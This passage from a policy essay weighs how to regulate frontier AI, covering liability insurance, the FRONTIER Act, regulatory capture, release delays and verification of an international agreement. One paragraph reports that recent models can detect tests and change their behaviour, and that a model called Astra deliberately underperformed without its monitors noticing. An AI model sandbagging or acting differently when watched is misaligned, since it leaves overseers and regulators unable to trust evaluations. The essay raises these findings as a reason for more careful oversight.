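Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the company had to insure against the full 1,000 units, a fair premium would be 20 without the safeguards and 5 with them, so it would spend 3 on safeguards to save 15 in premiums. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the company, much as the nuclear industry's insurer uses INPO's ratings.

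But an insurer has to estimate the risk, and nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to base a premium on. The insurer also has to be able to pay, and one flaw in a popular model could harm thousands of customers on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen separately. Some American insurers have begun to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies. The nuclear industry covers very large losses with a shared pool of roughly $16 billion that every American reactor operator must pay into after a serious accident. The law caps the operators' liability at about that amount, so the public might bear any losses above it.

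Harm can also be hard to trace. A criminal might use three companies' models and an altered open-weight one to attack a hospital with poor security. The hospital would struggle to prove which developer's carelessness caused the harm. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the expected payments in the table would halve again, and the company would have even less reason to buy the safeguards.

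Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that regulation should add to existing liability without weakening it, and that a company should not escape a lawsuit merely by obeying AI legislation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but is not enough on its own. Payment after the event also cannot compensate people who have died.

### Whether regulation would protect the largest companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, calls Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large laboratories can afford the fixed costs of such rules, but the many small companies that adapt models for business customers cannot.

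Fixed compliance costs favour large firms. If complying with a law cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 40% of a $50 million one. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by limiting the expensive duties to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026) likewise stresses that the requirements depend on a developer's size. A start-up with a small custom model would have no duties under the Act.

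Sacks's point is stronger in borderline cases. The bill adds the computing used for a model's original training to the computing used for later changes. A small firm that substantially modified a very large open model might therefore qualify as a frontier developer and have to publish reports. Lawmakers could exempt firms that add little computing of their own, but they would have to be careful, because a small change can remove a model's safeguards.

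Large companies can also capture a regulator by keeping the rules weak. Anthropic and OpenAI have both offered Congress their own proposals, and Anthropic's would require the government to win in court before blocking a model. Lawmakers need the companies' knowledge, but they can ask for it in public and compare it with advice from people who have no commercial interest.

### Regulators who know less than the companies

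Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated products. Aviation, his preferred model, has had this problem. The American regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and the company did not fully explain a new flight control system. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

Governments can employ capable testers, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute, but the institute published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra only after the release. A law could give such a body earlier access and require the developer to wait for its answer. The law could also make the developer prove its case, so that an unconvinced regulator would not have to find the flaw.

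Access may not be enough for the most capable models. Rost argues that oversight depends on being able to evaluate the thing overseen, and that recent models can detect a test and change their behaviour, even when evaluators can see the weights and training records. His comparison of six systems of oversight rests on one person's ratings, and he says it cannot separate the effects of more capable AI and weaker institutions. But OpenAI found that Astra could deliberately underperform without its monitors noticing, which supports his concern. In such a case, the developer may know little more than the regulator, which is a reason to delay release whoever decides.

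Outside testing also needs rules that make companies act on the results. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior" by themselves. She wants common measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a legal duty to fix what the testers find.

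### Models outside the law's reach

American law can reach foreign companies that do business in the United States, and the EU applies its rules to any model on its market. Neither can do much about models whose weights a Chinese developer publishes for anyone to download. A strict law might push some users towards those models.

For domestic models, the FRONTIER Act treats publishing the weights as a significant change that calls for a new risk assessment. For foreign models, Amodei relies on slowing China down. He wants the United States to restrict exports of chips and chip-making machines, stop Chinese firms from using data centres abroad, and prevent the theft of weights and research secrets. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers.

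A domestic law could give defenders the months it takes open models to catch up, but these measures would not keep a dangerous ability scarce forever.

### Delays to useful products

Delaying a new model harms people it would have helped, and bad rules can outlast the technology they were written for. A Lawfare article warns that today's regulatory mistakes will "harden tomorrow into obstacles to innovation". It recommends temporary laws and suggests that doing nothing may sometimes be best.

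Lawmakers can limit in advance how long a review delays a release. American companies planning a large merger generally have to notify the government and wait 30 days. If the government neither asks for more information nor goes to court, they can go ahead. A similar rule for frontier models would guarantee testers time to work without letting a slow agency hold a product back indefinitely. The FRONTIER Act's orders also expire unless the Secretary makes a new finding.

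Thirty days would have been enough to run many tests on GPT-6 Astra, but perhaps not to build new ones. The AI Security Institute's simulated network took five months to build. An agency would therefore need difficult tests ready before each model arrived.

### Who should judge what the public needs

A company has no mandate to decide which capabilities the public needs, and an official who could ban any model that seemed undesirable would have enormous power. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of generative AI service to the public, and the assessment covers political content as well as danger. An American president might be tempted to block a critic's product. Amodei therefore wants to limit the government's authority to specific risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.

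Legislatures can decide openly, through general rules, whether some kinds of AI should be deployed. The EU AI Act bans software that infers the emotions of workers or students, except for medical or safety reasons, and the ban would apply even if the software worked perfectly. Sanders's bill rests on the same kind of judgement about superintelligence. Voters can see which legislators supported such a rule and can replace them, which they can't do with a company's safety committee.

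A legislature is too slow to judge each new model, but it could decide which uses are unacceptable and how much risk the public should bear, then leave an agency to apply those limits and publish its reasons. The FRONTIER Act does only part of this, because it requires assessors to compare benefits with catastrophic risk without specifying how to weigh them. American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so judges might end up deciding what the comparison means.

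### An international agreement

A national law cannot stop a race between countries. VandeHei and Allen report that on 30 November Demis Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI. Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, argues that limits in one country would be symbolic if others ignored them. He points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but admits that someone would have to define the limits on AI, measure them and check that everyone complied.

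The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists terms Amodei has suggested for such a deal: tests before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a ban on certain uses, such as designing biological weapons. The two governments have so far taken a smaller step, with the White House moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this in his November essay.

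Large training runs are the easiest thing to check. A chip common in 2024 can do about 10^15 operations a second in theory, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 chips 90 days. With cooling, they would use around 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Inspectors could look for such sites using chip sales, electricity records and satellite images.

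They would also need to know what the chips were doing. The website Keep the Future Human describes "attested training", in which a developer produces cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing power used to train a model. It also describes models that run only while they receive a regularly renewed licence signal, so an authority could switch a model off by withholding the signal. Such methods might let a country prove it had kept to a limit without revealing its secrets, but both sides would have to trust the chips.

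Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while international inspectors regularly visited the sites it had declared. After the programme came to light in 1991, the inspectors' agency sought wider powers to look elsewhere. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need similar powers, since a country could spread its computing over several undeclared sites.

Some of Amodei's terms would be harder to check than the size of a training run. A chip count would not show whether a laboratory was using its newest model to design the next one, or whether a test before release had been conducted honestly. Inspectors would need access to the laboratories, which neither government is likely to grant quickly.

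AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be better to start with domestic regulation. The United States could then try out waiting periods and inspections on its own companies, and would have working methods to offer when it asked China to accept the same.
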